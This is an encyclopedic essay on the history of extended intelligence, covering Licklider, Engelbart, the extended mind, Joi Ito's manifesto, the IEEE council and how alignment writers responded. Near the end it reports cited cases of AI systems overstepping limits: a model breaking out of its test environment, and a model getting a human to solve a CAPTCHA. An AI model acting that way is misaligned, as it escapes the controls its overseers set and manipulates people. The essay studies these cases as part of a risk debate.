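# Extended intelligence and autonomous AI: where the idea came from and how it was received

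## Earlier ideas: symbiosis, augmentation and the extended mind

Extended intelligence is the view that intelligence belongs to networks of people, machines and institutions, so engineers should design artificial intelligence (AI) as part of such a network and not as a rival mind. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, proposed the idea in a 2016 essay. In 2018 the IEEE Standards Association, the standards arm of a professional engineering society, founded a council with the Media Lab to promote it.

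Extended intelligence was a response to a different view of where AI leads, which has its own terms. Autonomous AI, or an AI agent, is a system that pursues a task over many steps with little or no human direction. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The singularity is a predicted point at which AI improves so fast that it goes beyond human understanding. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper in favour of merging AI and humanity, points out that the usual account of alignment treats them as separate parties whose interests may or may not agree. But since about 1960 some researchers had treated a person and a machine as a single unit, though they disagreed about how long that unit would last.

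### People and computers as partners

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would one day work together as closely as the fig tree and the small wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without this wasp, its only insect pollinator, whose larvae live in the tree's ovary and depend on it for food. Licklider wrote that no such partnership between people and computers yet existed.

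Computers at the time solved problems that somebody had already fully formulated. Licklider illustrated this limitation by imagining a commander using one to direct a battle. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer. The answer arrives on a sheet of paper 20 feet long, after the battle has ended. Licklider wanted a computer that could help people while they were still formulating the problem, and that could keep pace with events.

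Licklider's evidence that such help was worth having came only from observing himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he logged what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. To compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, he spent several hours converting the figures, because no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he chose his problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, and one scientist's log is weak evidence of how other people work. But the log makes it plausible that a machine could take over much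 of an expert's day without doing the part the expert would call thinking.

Licklider divided the work accordingly. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years". They would also ask the questions, form the hypotheses, define the criteria, judge the results and handle very improbable situations, for which the machine had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw graphs and look things up. He also expected it to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, though in "a clearly secondary status".

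Licklider distinguished symbiosis from what J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man". In that older arrangement, the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, while the machine extended first the arm and then the eye. The human was the only organism in the system. Licklider also saw the reverse in large computer centres, where people did whatever the designers had failed to automate, and he did not call that symbiosis either. In 1960, then, he associated the word "extended" with an arrangement he wanted to move beyond.

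Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he preferred to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts by conceding "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". Symbiosis would fill the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be intellectually the most creative and exciting in human history, but he also expected them to end, which complicates citing him against the idea of superintelligence.

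In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an electrical engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined his aim as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He set no end date for this aim, which later became known as intelligence augmentation, or IA. He started from the idea that everyone approaches hard problems with artifacts (tools and other physical objects), a language that divides the world into concepts, methods for organising their work, and the training needed to use all of these. He called this combination an H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He wanted engineers to improve it as one system, because a change to any part matters only through the processes that use it.

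One of his examples is a writing machine, imaginary in 1962, that would allow ways of working now mostly familiar from word processors. It is an electric typewriter that prints each character with an invisible code in the ink. When the writer runs a pencil-like stylus over a line of old text, the machine types the line again. This saves some retyping and also changes how the writer composes. A writer who can copy passages so easily will put down thoughts in any order, then compile a reordered draft when they get too tangled. Because the working record is now easy to update, the writer can also keep special files that feed into current work, and those files make even more elaborate procedures possible. These changes affect larger tasks such as planning, and they can also bring into use lower-level abilities that had no purpose before.

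Engelbart also tested the idea in reverse, by making a writing tool worse. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, had to write larger when they hurried, and soon had tired arms. He argued that if this had been the only writing tool available, record-keeping would have developed differently, and with it commerce and government. The test itself showed only that a clumsy tool makes writing harder. Engelbart presented the larger claim, that the tools for handling symbols shape a culture's language and thought, as a hypothesis.

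Engelbart was bolder about where intelligence is located. He suggested that a computer's intelligence can't be found in any single layer of its programs, circuits or materials. He described it as "elusively distributed throughout a hierarchy of functional processes" and dependent on how they are organised. He thought the same was true of nerve cells in a brain, and of a person with tools. Of all the ideas from this period, this one comes closest to extended intelligence, although the system he analysed in 1962 included only one person.

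Colleagues had joked that he was after an "intelligence amplifier", a term from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby treated intelligence as the power to select well from many possibilities. In Krippendorff's summary, in *Intelligence Amplification*, one part of an amplifier generates courses of action and another picks among them by an outside criterion. The two parts exchange information until a course of action meets the criterion. A designer need not know the range of options in advance, so the machine can choose better than its designer could. Krippendorff's example is a chess program that computes more alternatives than its programmer can and remembers its successes and failures. *Intelligence Amplifier*, a TIME magazine report on Ashby's proposal, compared the device to a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies the driver's muscles.

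Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification" because he did not think he was making anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it on the condition that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. He kept Ashby's idea that the result could exceed what a person manages unaided, but did not adopt his selecting machine. In another of Engelbart's illustrations, an architect works at a large screen with a computer "clerk". The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. In Ashby's amplifier, people set the criterion and build the machine, but the machine chooses, which makes it closer to autonomous AI than its name suggests.

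The best-known account of this history, John Markoff's in *The Future of Work*, presents it as a contest between two laboratories. In the 1960s, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and Engelbart set up their laboratories on different sides of the Stanford campus, at about the same distance from it. McCarthy wanted to build machines that could simulate human capabilities and thought it would take a decade. Engelbart wanted to extend what people could do and let small groups of workers amplify their intellectual powers together. In Markoff's account, AI researchers and designers of human-computer interaction became two camps, AI and IA, which have largely worked in isolation ever since. He cites Boston Dynamics' robots as a product of the AI camp and Apple's voice assistant Siri as a product of the augmentation camp. He argues that engineers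 can choose whether to give people a role in the systems they design.

This journalist's scheme classifies people better than it classifies machines. Even so, Licklider fits neither camp, since he wanted people and computers to work as partners but expected computers to replace people later. Engelbart himself remarked that the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries, by which he meant the slow accumulation of tools and methods for thinking. Markoff also sees the difficulty, and calls it a paradox that technologies that extend people's intellectual power can also displace them. A program that triples one lawyer's output augments that lawyer and may put two others out of work. Whether a system counts as AI or IA therefore depends a good deal on who buys it and how they use it.

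### The extended mind

Engelbart, an engineer, located intelligence in a system of person and tools, but his programme did not require the tools to be literally part of anyone's mind. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that tools can be part of the mind. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit, which they would otherwise have to work out in their heads. Clark and Chalmers drew a general rule from such cases: if a process in the world would count as thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

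Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for her, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that he also had this belief before he looked up the address, and that part of the belief was in the notebook.

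Clark and Chalmers did not count everything a person can look up as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook counts because he consults it constantly, can easily get the information in it, trusts that information automatically when he reads it, and wrote it down because he had already accepted it. They were unsure whether the last condition is necessary, but considered the other three crucial. They also allowed that another person could fill the notebook's role, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility, as when a waiter remembers a regular customer's favourite dishes.

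Clark and Chalmers answered some objections in the paper itself. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, for example, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. A more lasting objection came later, mainly from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argued that being connected to a thinking process does not make a thing part of it. They added that the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people agree to read them that way, whereas brain states carry their meaning without any such agreement. Clark replied that not every part of a thinking process needs to carry meaning in that way. Someone who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles is surely thinking, although the circles stand for sets only by convention. This reply weakens the argument about meaning more than the one about connection, because one can accept that Otto depends completely on the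 notebook and still describe him as a man using a very good tool. Clark and Chalmers noted that if they are right, interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person.

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers doubted that the Internet would qualify, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, makes the question harder. A chatbot is easily available, and a heavy user may consult it about everything. But it composes sentences the user has never seen, let alone accepted, and a user who trusts them automatically will absorb the errors too. Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 essay for *Nature Communications*, arguing that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools and that generative AI continues the practice. He pointed to Go players,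 whose moves became more original after programs had surpassed human champions. He also argued that users would have to learn when to trust such systems, whereas Otto trusted his notebook automatically. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that generative AI needs its own category and coined "midtended" for work that falls between what a person creates by intention and what an extended process contributes from outside.

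Later versions of the theory also put less weight on likeness. Otto's notebook stands in for a failing memory, but *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of extended-mind theory in which outside tools matter because they complement the brain by doing what it does badly. Licklider had likewise argued for partnership between people and computers because they are dissimilar. Still, a person can accept everything Clark and Chalmers wrote about Otto and deny that a company or a city is intelligent. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that extended-mind theory is about when a resource becomes part of one individual's cognitive system, while distributed cognition is about how people, artifacts and established practices share cognitive work. Extended intelligence makes a claim about networks and institutions, so it needs something more like distributed cognition.

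### "Augmented intelligence" as a label

Outside philosophy, the idea of augmentation returned as a name for products. IBM, then selling its Watson software to hospitals and other businesses, told the White House in 2016 that it preferred "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because its systems were meant to enhance human expertise, not replicate it. The American Medical Association adopted the term in its first policy on the subject in 2018. In its definition, the association stresses the technology's assistive role, and it still uses the abbreviation "AI" in its documents, now to mean augmented intelligence. Deloitte, a consultancy, called for a return to the older phrase "intelligence augmentation", with the aim of building machines that help people think better.

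"Augmented intelligence" now mostly means that a person stays involved in the decision. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a 2025 review of terms for combinations of people and machines, lists it as a possible name for a system with a human in the loop, and finds the terminology confusing. The term does not refer to a kind of software, so the same program for reading X-rays is augmented intelligence when a radiologist checks each result and autonomous AI when the hospital stops asking for the check.

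## The case for extended intelligence made by Joi Ito and the IEEE council

In *Extended Intelligence*, Joi Ito asked where intelligence lies, a question he thought came before the choice between artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation. The essay came out of conversations at the Media Lab, and his colleague Kevin Slavin helped write it. It was public by 26 February 2016, when De Biase (2016) quoted it in *Intelligenza estesa*, on his Italian blog. People were then debating when machines would become more intelligent than humans and whether the machines would keep humans as pets or eliminate them, but Ito thought these debates had started from the wrong question.

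Ito proposed that intelligence is "a fundamentally distributed phenomenon" that has always existed across a network of many minds and machines, not within any single mind. On this view, a new AI system joins a network that was already intelligent, and everyone in the network is part of the resulting intelligence. Ito posed most of this as questions and gave little argument for it. For support, he cited Clark and Chalmers on the extended mind and quoted Markoff on McCarthy and Engelbart, but he did not mention Licklider.

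People have no special standing in this picture. Ito imagined a vast network in which "bits, atoms, cells and circuits" each do what they do best, and he described them as "fungible in many ways", meaning often interchangeable. That is unlikely to reassure people who fear being replaced. He accepted that the network could go "horribly wrong" and become a hive mind like the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs its victims into one collective. He wrote that neither better machine learning nor a moratorium on research would prevent this, and he wanted researchers to work on the connections between people and machines instead.

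The essay ends with a long list of Media Lab projects that were meant to do so. Usually an engineer adjusts a learning algorithm and its data, and finds out later how it performs in the world. One group at the lab was instead bringing working professionals into the training, so that the system would learn with more of their context. Another planned to collect ethical norms from communities, train machines on them and then let society test the machines. The list also includes brain probes, sociable robots for children and a small self-driving vehicle that signals its intentions to pedestrians. Ito saw this variety as the idea in action, but the variety also makes it hard to say which AI projects the idea would rule out.

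### A manifesto against the singularity

The 2016 essay was short and mostly hopeful, but Ito's next statement was much angrier. He had long planned a manifesto against the singularity, and he found an occasion for it when the literary agent John Brockman invited him to discuss *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Its author, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, had founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. A draft of Ito's *Resisting Reduction* (2017) appeared in October 2017, and Boing Boing (2017) reported a much improved "1.0" version on 20 December. Ito also put version 1.0 on his own website under the title *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*.

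The manifesto begins with photosynthesis. Plants turn water, carbon dioxide and sunlight into glucose and oxygen, and other organisms have evolved to live on what the plants produce. Biologists often call such molecules "currencies". There is no master currency that all the others convert into, and Ito credited this with much of nature's resilience, because thousands of exchanges regulate one another. Modern society runs mainly on money and power. He compared corporations that pursue endless growth to cancers, whose cells, unlike healthy ones, do not stop growing in response to their surroundings.

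He then described belief in the singularity as a religion that grew out of this worship of growth. In his account, its followers became rich by using computers to solve problems that everyone had called impossible, and they concluded that computers would in time solve everything else. He said that success and groupthink reinforce each other in Silicon Valley, with little to correct them. Ito expected such people to reply that their ideas rest on science and evidence. He answered that they rely more on trajectories than on established facts, and that more computation makes people "only more computationally powerful", not more intelligent.

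Ito next challenged the trajectories themselves. He argued that most growth in nature follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, and that the beginning of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. This resemblance holds in the simplest S-curve, the logistic, where a quantity x grows at the rate rx(1 − x/K), with r the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is almost exactly exponential. As x approaches K, growth stops. Early data therefore cannot justify a forecast of endless growth, but they are just as little use for estimating K. If the ceiling for machines is far above human ability, superintelligence could arrive well before the curve flattens. Ito's own example has this problem, since he wrote that pandemics run their course but may cause an extinction first.

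A happy singularity also requires faith that a powerful enough system will learn to regulate itself. Ito thought corporations were good evidence against this. Wiener had called them "machines of flesh and blood". They can do more than any of their members and last as long as they stay solvent, so Ito described the corporation as "arguably an amortal super-intelligence", meaning one that does not die of old age. Many corporations had gained great power and drifted from their original missions. This is the best argument in the manifesto, and someone who fears superintelligence could accept nearly all of it, because it describes a powerful system that harms people by pursuing a narrow goal.

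Ito drew his alternative from second-order cybernetics, a later development in the field that treats the observer as part of the system. Wiener's generation had mostly assumed that a scientist could observe a system from outside and that an engineer could then regulate it. Ito quoted Slavin's version of the newer idea: "You're Not Stuck In Traffic—You Are Traffic." He argued that problems such as climate change and chronic disease often result from the tools people used to solve earlier problems, so more resources and more control will not solve them. He summed up the attitude he wanted as "Humility over Control".

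In practice this meant what he called participant design, in which a system's members design it from within. They would aim for flourishing, which he defined as "vigor and health rather than scale or power", and would judge a system by how creatively it adapts, how resilient it is and how interestingly it uses resources. Ito even said that building systems that take part responsibly in larger ones matters more than trying to control, design or even understand them. Yet he wrote that machines with emergent intelligence have "discernibly different goals and methodologies" from ours, and he did not explain how taking part in a larger system would change those goals.

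Ito wanted to begin with culture, which he thought offered the best chance of a real correction. He drew on the systems scientist Donella Meadows, who had ranked the places where people can intervene in a complex system. In her ranking, adjusting a parameter, such as a tax rate, does little. Changing the rules does more, and changing the system's goals, or the paradigm behind them, does most. Ito also quoted Andrew Fletcher, a Scottish politician who cared more about writing a nation's songs than its laws, and found hope in the Shinto priests who have rebuilt the Ise Shrine every twenty years for 1,300 years. His argument would be little help to someone deciding whether to release a particular AI system, but it set off a discussion that led to *Against Reduction*, a book of essays by other writers.

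### The council and its definition

The manifesto also praised the IEEE for drafting AI guidelines centred on human wellbeing. In *Embracing a Future with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Ito (2018) recalled meeting John Havens, who led that work, at an Aspen Institute round table. Ito had thought of the IEEE as a place where engineers worked out technical standards, and Havens's interest in ethics surprised him. A group met on 20 December 2017 and agreed on the basis of a joint council within a few hours.

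IEEE and the MIT Media Lab launched the Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) on 22 June 2018, with about 50 members and Havens as executive director. Its three projects were to produce articles, webinars and a curriculum on extended intelligence; to write a model data policy to help people regain control of their digital identities; and to create a template for measuring wellbeing more broadly than gross domestic product (GDP) does. Around the time of the launch, Ito said in WIRED's *A Plea for AI That Serves Humanity Instead of Replacing It* that it was "more helpful and accurate" to think of machines as augmenting collective intelligence than as separate from people or hostile to them.

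The Council on Extended Intelligence published *The Case for Extended Intelligence*, a report that also requested comments, in February 2019. Havens, Andre Uhl and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, wrote the part on extended intelligence. They defined it as "the awareness resulting from values-driven participant design" among people, institutions and technology, with priority given to human and environmental flourishing.

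In 2016, Ito had made a claim about where thinking happens, and if he was right, extended intelligence exists whether or not anybody designs it well. The council instead defined it as something people achieve through a good process. The difference matters most for the hive mind. In Ito's essay the Borg are extended intelligence gone wrong, but under the council's definition they are not extended intelligence at all, because nobody designed them with the participants' values in mind. Because the definition excludes such bad examples, they don't count against extended intelligence, but the idea can't be used to explain them either.

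The change was gradual. In July 2018 the IEEE Standards Association's *Reversing Reductionism with The Council on Extended Intelligence* already described extended intelligence as a matter of "recognizing our connection to others". Uhl, who had also worked on the manifesto, later discussed the idea with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister and a member of the council (Uhl and Tang, 2019). He said that he, Ito and others at the Media Lab had first connected over a shared interest in awareness, and that he personally considered extended intelligence "a deeply spiritual concept". The council also kept the older claim. Its vision statement, *A Vision for Responsible Participant Design*, repeated almost word for word Ito's line that intelligence does not form in any one collection of "neurons or code", but now presented it as a hypothesis.

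### Capabilities, agency and dissent

The Council on Extended Intelligence also replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "autonomous and intelligent systems". It preferred the word "capabilities" when describing machines, so that the public would not mistake software for a person. A system could count as autonomous within a domain if it kept accomplishing its tasks when conditions there changed. The roboticist Edson Prestes wanted to reserve the word "intelligence" for humans, because machines do not understand the steps they take.

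There are good reasons to avoid treating software as a person, but the new vocabulary fits poorly with Ito's network, in which circuits and cells contributed on similar terms. If machines have only capabilities, then people do the thinking and machines extend it, which is close to what Engelbart said in 1962. Ito seems to have remained undecided. In an essay excerpted in the report, he and Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE Standards Association suggested that the natural environment might produce intelligence, and they left open whether machines were sophisticated enough to do so too.

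Other members disagreed more openly. Amandeep Gill, who ran the secretariat of a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, called extended intelligence a step forward but thought it was incomplete if it stopped at teams of humans and machines. He warned that careless use of the word "intelligence" risked "leaking agency to software". By contrast, Hruy Tsegaye, the founder of iCog Labs, thought artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle the full range of human tasks, could have both rational and emotional intelligence and might be conscious, though he granted that people often do not count today's narrow AI as intelligent. He asked whether people were ready to "babysit such a powerful entity" and whose values it would learn. These questions raised the alignment problem in a report meant to draw attention away from machines considered in isolation.

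Like Ito, the computer scientist Alex Pentland described AI and a human organisation as one continuous network. He was also working on a legal framework that would let an AI agent act as a person's fiduciary, someone with a duty to serve that person's interests. Sara Rendtorff-Smith of the Media Lab agreed that AI extends people, and asked "an extension of whom?" Her question is a better guide for a designer than the official definition, because a network can become more intelligent while most of the people in it lose power.

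Most of the report is about data and measurement, where the proposals are more definite. The council had already asked the British data regulator to let children, or their parents, set machine-readable privacy terms. In the section on wellbeing, the council noted that Canada's GDP grew more than five times as fast as the country's total wealth, including natural and human assets, between 1980 and 2015. It also proposed measuring mental health with wearable sensors, social media posts and phone records. It wanted privacy protections for this data, but a few pages earlier it had condemned the tracking of behaviour as a threat to democracy.

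Mahmud Farooque, a council member at Arizona State University, described a concrete plan to try participant design. He said critics had faulted his group's earlier public consultations because experts had chosen the questions and citizens only discussed them. For a project on the future of the internet, his group planned pilots in which citizens would help choose the questions, before larger discussions in 100 countries. This is a sensible method for public debate about technology, but it does not show how ordinary users would take part in training a particular AI system.

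### How it differs from augmentation

Havens told InformationWeek that the earlier idea of augmented intelligence centres on the human, while extended intelligence takes in the relationships among people, machines and the environment. Engelbart had analysed a person with tools, language and training, whereas the council analysed a society and included the natural world.

Uhl and Tang compared "augmented" intelligence to eyeglasses or a bicycle, and described "assistive" intelligence as a demand that machines with more autonomy stay subservient to people and the planet. Tang thought extended intelligence went "a step further", because it treats machines as catalysts for change in people and societies, but conceded that it was harder to explain. The comparison shows why the idea appealed to people who already wanted social reform, and how little it depends on any particular fact about AI.

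At the start of its report, the Council on Extended Intelligence recalled that some researchers had hoped for intelligent agents and others for extensions of the human mind, but it did not name or build on predecessors such as Licklider, Engelbart, Clark and Chalmers. Even Meadows appears only in a survey question.

### After 2019

The council promised to publish the responses to its survey by the summer of 2019 and a follow-up report at the end of the year. In June, Uhl told Tang that the challenge was now to put the first report into practice. The council had grown to about 100 members, was forming committees on strategy and membership, and hoped to start a branch in Asia. In September, Ito resigned from MIT after it became public that the Media Lab and his own investment funds had taken money from Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender.

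The follow-up report seems never to have appeared. In November 2025 the Council on Extended Intelligence still had only the February 2019 report on its website, along with a promise to use the survey responses "later in 2019". In June 2026 the MIT Media Lab's *Council on Extended Intelligence* page still announced that the two organisations were "joining forces to launch" the council. The council has probably been dormant for years. It never had the authority to write standards for ethical design. Its IEEE partner had separate working groups for that more practical task from the start.

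In 2021 Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen and colleagues made a fuller case for similar conclusions in *How AI Fails Us*. They argued that the leading vision of AI wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous, when it is social and relational. They objected that the pursuit of general AI rewards engineers for imitating people instead of adding to what people do together, and that it concentrates money and decisions in a small technical elite. They pointed out that personal computers and the internet came largely from the tradition of augmentation. They asked researchers and funders to shift research budgets from one centralised goal to many cooperative approaches, a more practical proposal than the change of culture Ito had hoped for.

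One of their examples was Taiwan's digital democracy, which Tang had described to Uhl. Each year citizens choose among about 100 proposals for improving public services. Everyone gets 99 points, and casting n votes for one proposal uses n² points. A voter can therefore give one proposal at most nine votes, which uses 81 points and leaves 18 for the others. This makes people spread their support. The government coaches 20 teams for three months, picks five winners and commits to adopting their work. Tang also said that people of about 15 and 65 take part most in such schemes, partly because they have more time. The process gives participants real power, although it underrepresents people of working age and would work much the same without any AI.

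E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research and a co-author of *How AI Fails Us*, restated the position in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (November 2025). He called corporations, democracies and religions superintelligences that already exist. Ito had said much the same of corporations as an accusation, but Weyl meant it largely as praise, because such institutions let large communities achieve what individuals cannot. He argued that when engineers separate digital systems from people, the systems become dangerous because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable, and less useful because they do not fit into the way people produce things. His example of a better arrangement was Kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Workers received selected information about the whole production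 process so that they could improve their own part of it. Weyl described choosing what each worker needed to know as a bet.

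## How alignment writers and critics of technology responded

Ito wrote his manifesto against people who expect superintelligence, but few of them seem to have noticed it. Much of the argument about AI risk takes place on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Searches of these sites found no reply from a leading alignment writer to the manifesto or to the Council on Extended Intelligence. These searches miss comment threads, talks and deleted posts, so a reply may exist.

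Alignment writers had discussed the same idea under other names, sometimes before Ito published anything about it. Their works described below, from Bostrom's book to Aguirre's essay, show what a reply to the council would probably have contained, although they do not address the council or its version of extended intelligence.

### Networks as a stage on the way to superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: building artificial intelligence, copying a brain into software, enhancing people biologically, linking brains to computers, and improving networks and organisations. Ito's vast network combines several of these.

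Bostrom was skeptical of brain implants. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the slow step is interpreting them. Each brain also stores concepts in its own pattern, so connecting two brains would require a way to translate between them. He took networks more seriously, and thought that a large enough improvement in how people and machines work together could amount to a collective superintelligence.

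But he expected machines to go further. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles. A network of people and machines improves as its tools do, but its human members stay as slow as before. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once and a neuron does more than a transistor. Still, it is hard to see why the human parts of a network should limit it for ever. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a diagram of Bostrom's argument, has arrows from networks and organisations to AI, because better networks also help researchers build AI. *SRG 4*, a guide for a LessWrong reading group on the book, concludes that most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end. On this view, Ito could be right about where intelligence lies today but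 wrong about how long that will last. Licklider had similarly thought that symbiosis would not last.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build tool AI, which answers or advises and leaves action to people. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route that the driver is free to ignore. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that this arrangement would not last, because competitors whose systems act by themselves would be faster and cheaper than those who need a person to approve and carry out every action. Gwern added that the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a hard question and when to call on other software will learn more than one that takes whatever its operators supply.

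Gwern's argument threatens extended intelligence more directly than Bostrom's, since it implies that every employer has a motive to take people out of the process, one decision at a time. One objection is that language models got most of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which requires no action, so developers could combine a large passive model with a small amount of software that acts. But the combination still acts, so the objection does little to help anyone who wants people to keep making the decisions. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post, accepts Gwern's argument and calls it implausible that people will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI.

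### MIRI's answer to similar charges

MIRI came closest to answering Ito in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a 2017 reply to a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. The talk had made several of the charges Ito would make later that year, including the comparison with religion. MIRI answered that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that telling them apart requires looking at their arguments and results. That is correct, and a group can behave like a church and still make accurate predictions. But Ito was also explaining why rich engineers might fail to notice evidence against their beliefs. If he was right, outsiders should check the engineers' arguments more carefully rather than dismiss them.

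Cegłowski had also observed that a lone genius can do little, because a civilisation's power comes from combining many people's intelligence and experience. MIRI drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that software can combine faster than people can. It imagined a server farm with an Einstein on every blade and whole villages of Einsteins in a single rack. When one learned a skill, the others would soon have it too, and another could be added by copying rather than recruiting. This is the best answer to Ito's central claim, because intelligence can be entirely distributed, as he said, in a network that still consists mostly of machines.

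MIRI then listed five propositions and said that it would have much more sympathy for Cegłowski if it stopped believing any of them. They were:

- An agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
- Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
- A machine can use computational ability to improve itself, in a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
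- There are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that maximise whatever objective people assign them.
- Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain, so a general problem-solver would be easier to build without them.

Ito comes close to accepting the first of these propositions in his account of corporations, which also supports the fourth. MIRI used a similar example, a corporation that develops a complicated organisation to pursue the simple goal of maximising its value. Ito disagrees mainly with the third proposition, and his argument about S-curves is relevant to it.

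### Testing the S-curve argument

How much an S-curve would delay superintelligence depends on the height of its ceiling. Suppose that a machine's ability follows the logistic curve, with early growth rate r and ceiling K, and starts far below the human level H. With no ceiling it would reach H at a certain time. With a ceiling above H it arrives later, by approximately

(1/r) × ln[1 / (1 − H/K)].

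If the ceiling is twice the human level, the delay is ln 2/r, which is one doubling time at the early rate. If the ceiling is ten times the human level, the delay is about 0.15 of a doubling time. Even if the ceiling is only 1 per cent above the human level, the delay is less than seven doubling times. The machine fails to overtake people only if the ceiling is at or below the human level.

Evidence about the ceiling has to come from outside the curve. MIRI agreed that there are limits, since all the computers in the universe could not crack a 2048-bit encryption key by trying every possibility. But human ingenuity doesn't depend on such feats. MIRI also compared the experience a doctor and a machine can gather. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in 20 years, roughly as many as use Britain's National Health Service in 3.6 hours. A program trained on one year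 of the service's records would therefore have about 50,000 years' experience. This comparison measures the supply of data, not what a machine could learn from it, and records leave out much of what a doctor notices. In Go, at least, programs went well past the best human players, so the ceiling for that game is above human level.

Ito could still object that the formula represents ability as a single number. The ceiling may be high for mathematics and low for running a hospital, where experiments take as long as patients take to recover. A sudden leap in every field at once would then be less likely, but AI could still overtake people in the fields where the ceiling is high.

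### Alignment writers who favour augmentation

Some alignment writers want people and machines to work together in ways that Ito might have welcomed. In *Cyborgism* (2023), a LessWrong post, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed speeding up alignment research by pairing researchers with language models. The person would supply the goals, judgement and long-term plan, while the model would generate many possible continuations of a text, which a program called Loom displays as a branching tree for the user to prune and extend. Kees and janus preferred this to building automated researchers, because those would need more agency. They share Ito's interest in the connection between person and machine, but not his hope that better connections would remove the danger. They worried that their methods might also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

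Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, want to augment people without AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they called for an international ban on building superintelligence and recommended research on raising human intelligence, so that smarter people might one day solve the alignment problem. This is intelligence augmentation in a more literal sense than Engelbart's, which did not try to raise native intelligence. They reject the idea that AI can safely remain part of a system that augments people. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and another OpenAI model that devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The CAPTCHA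 case is weaker evidence because the evaluators gave that model hints.

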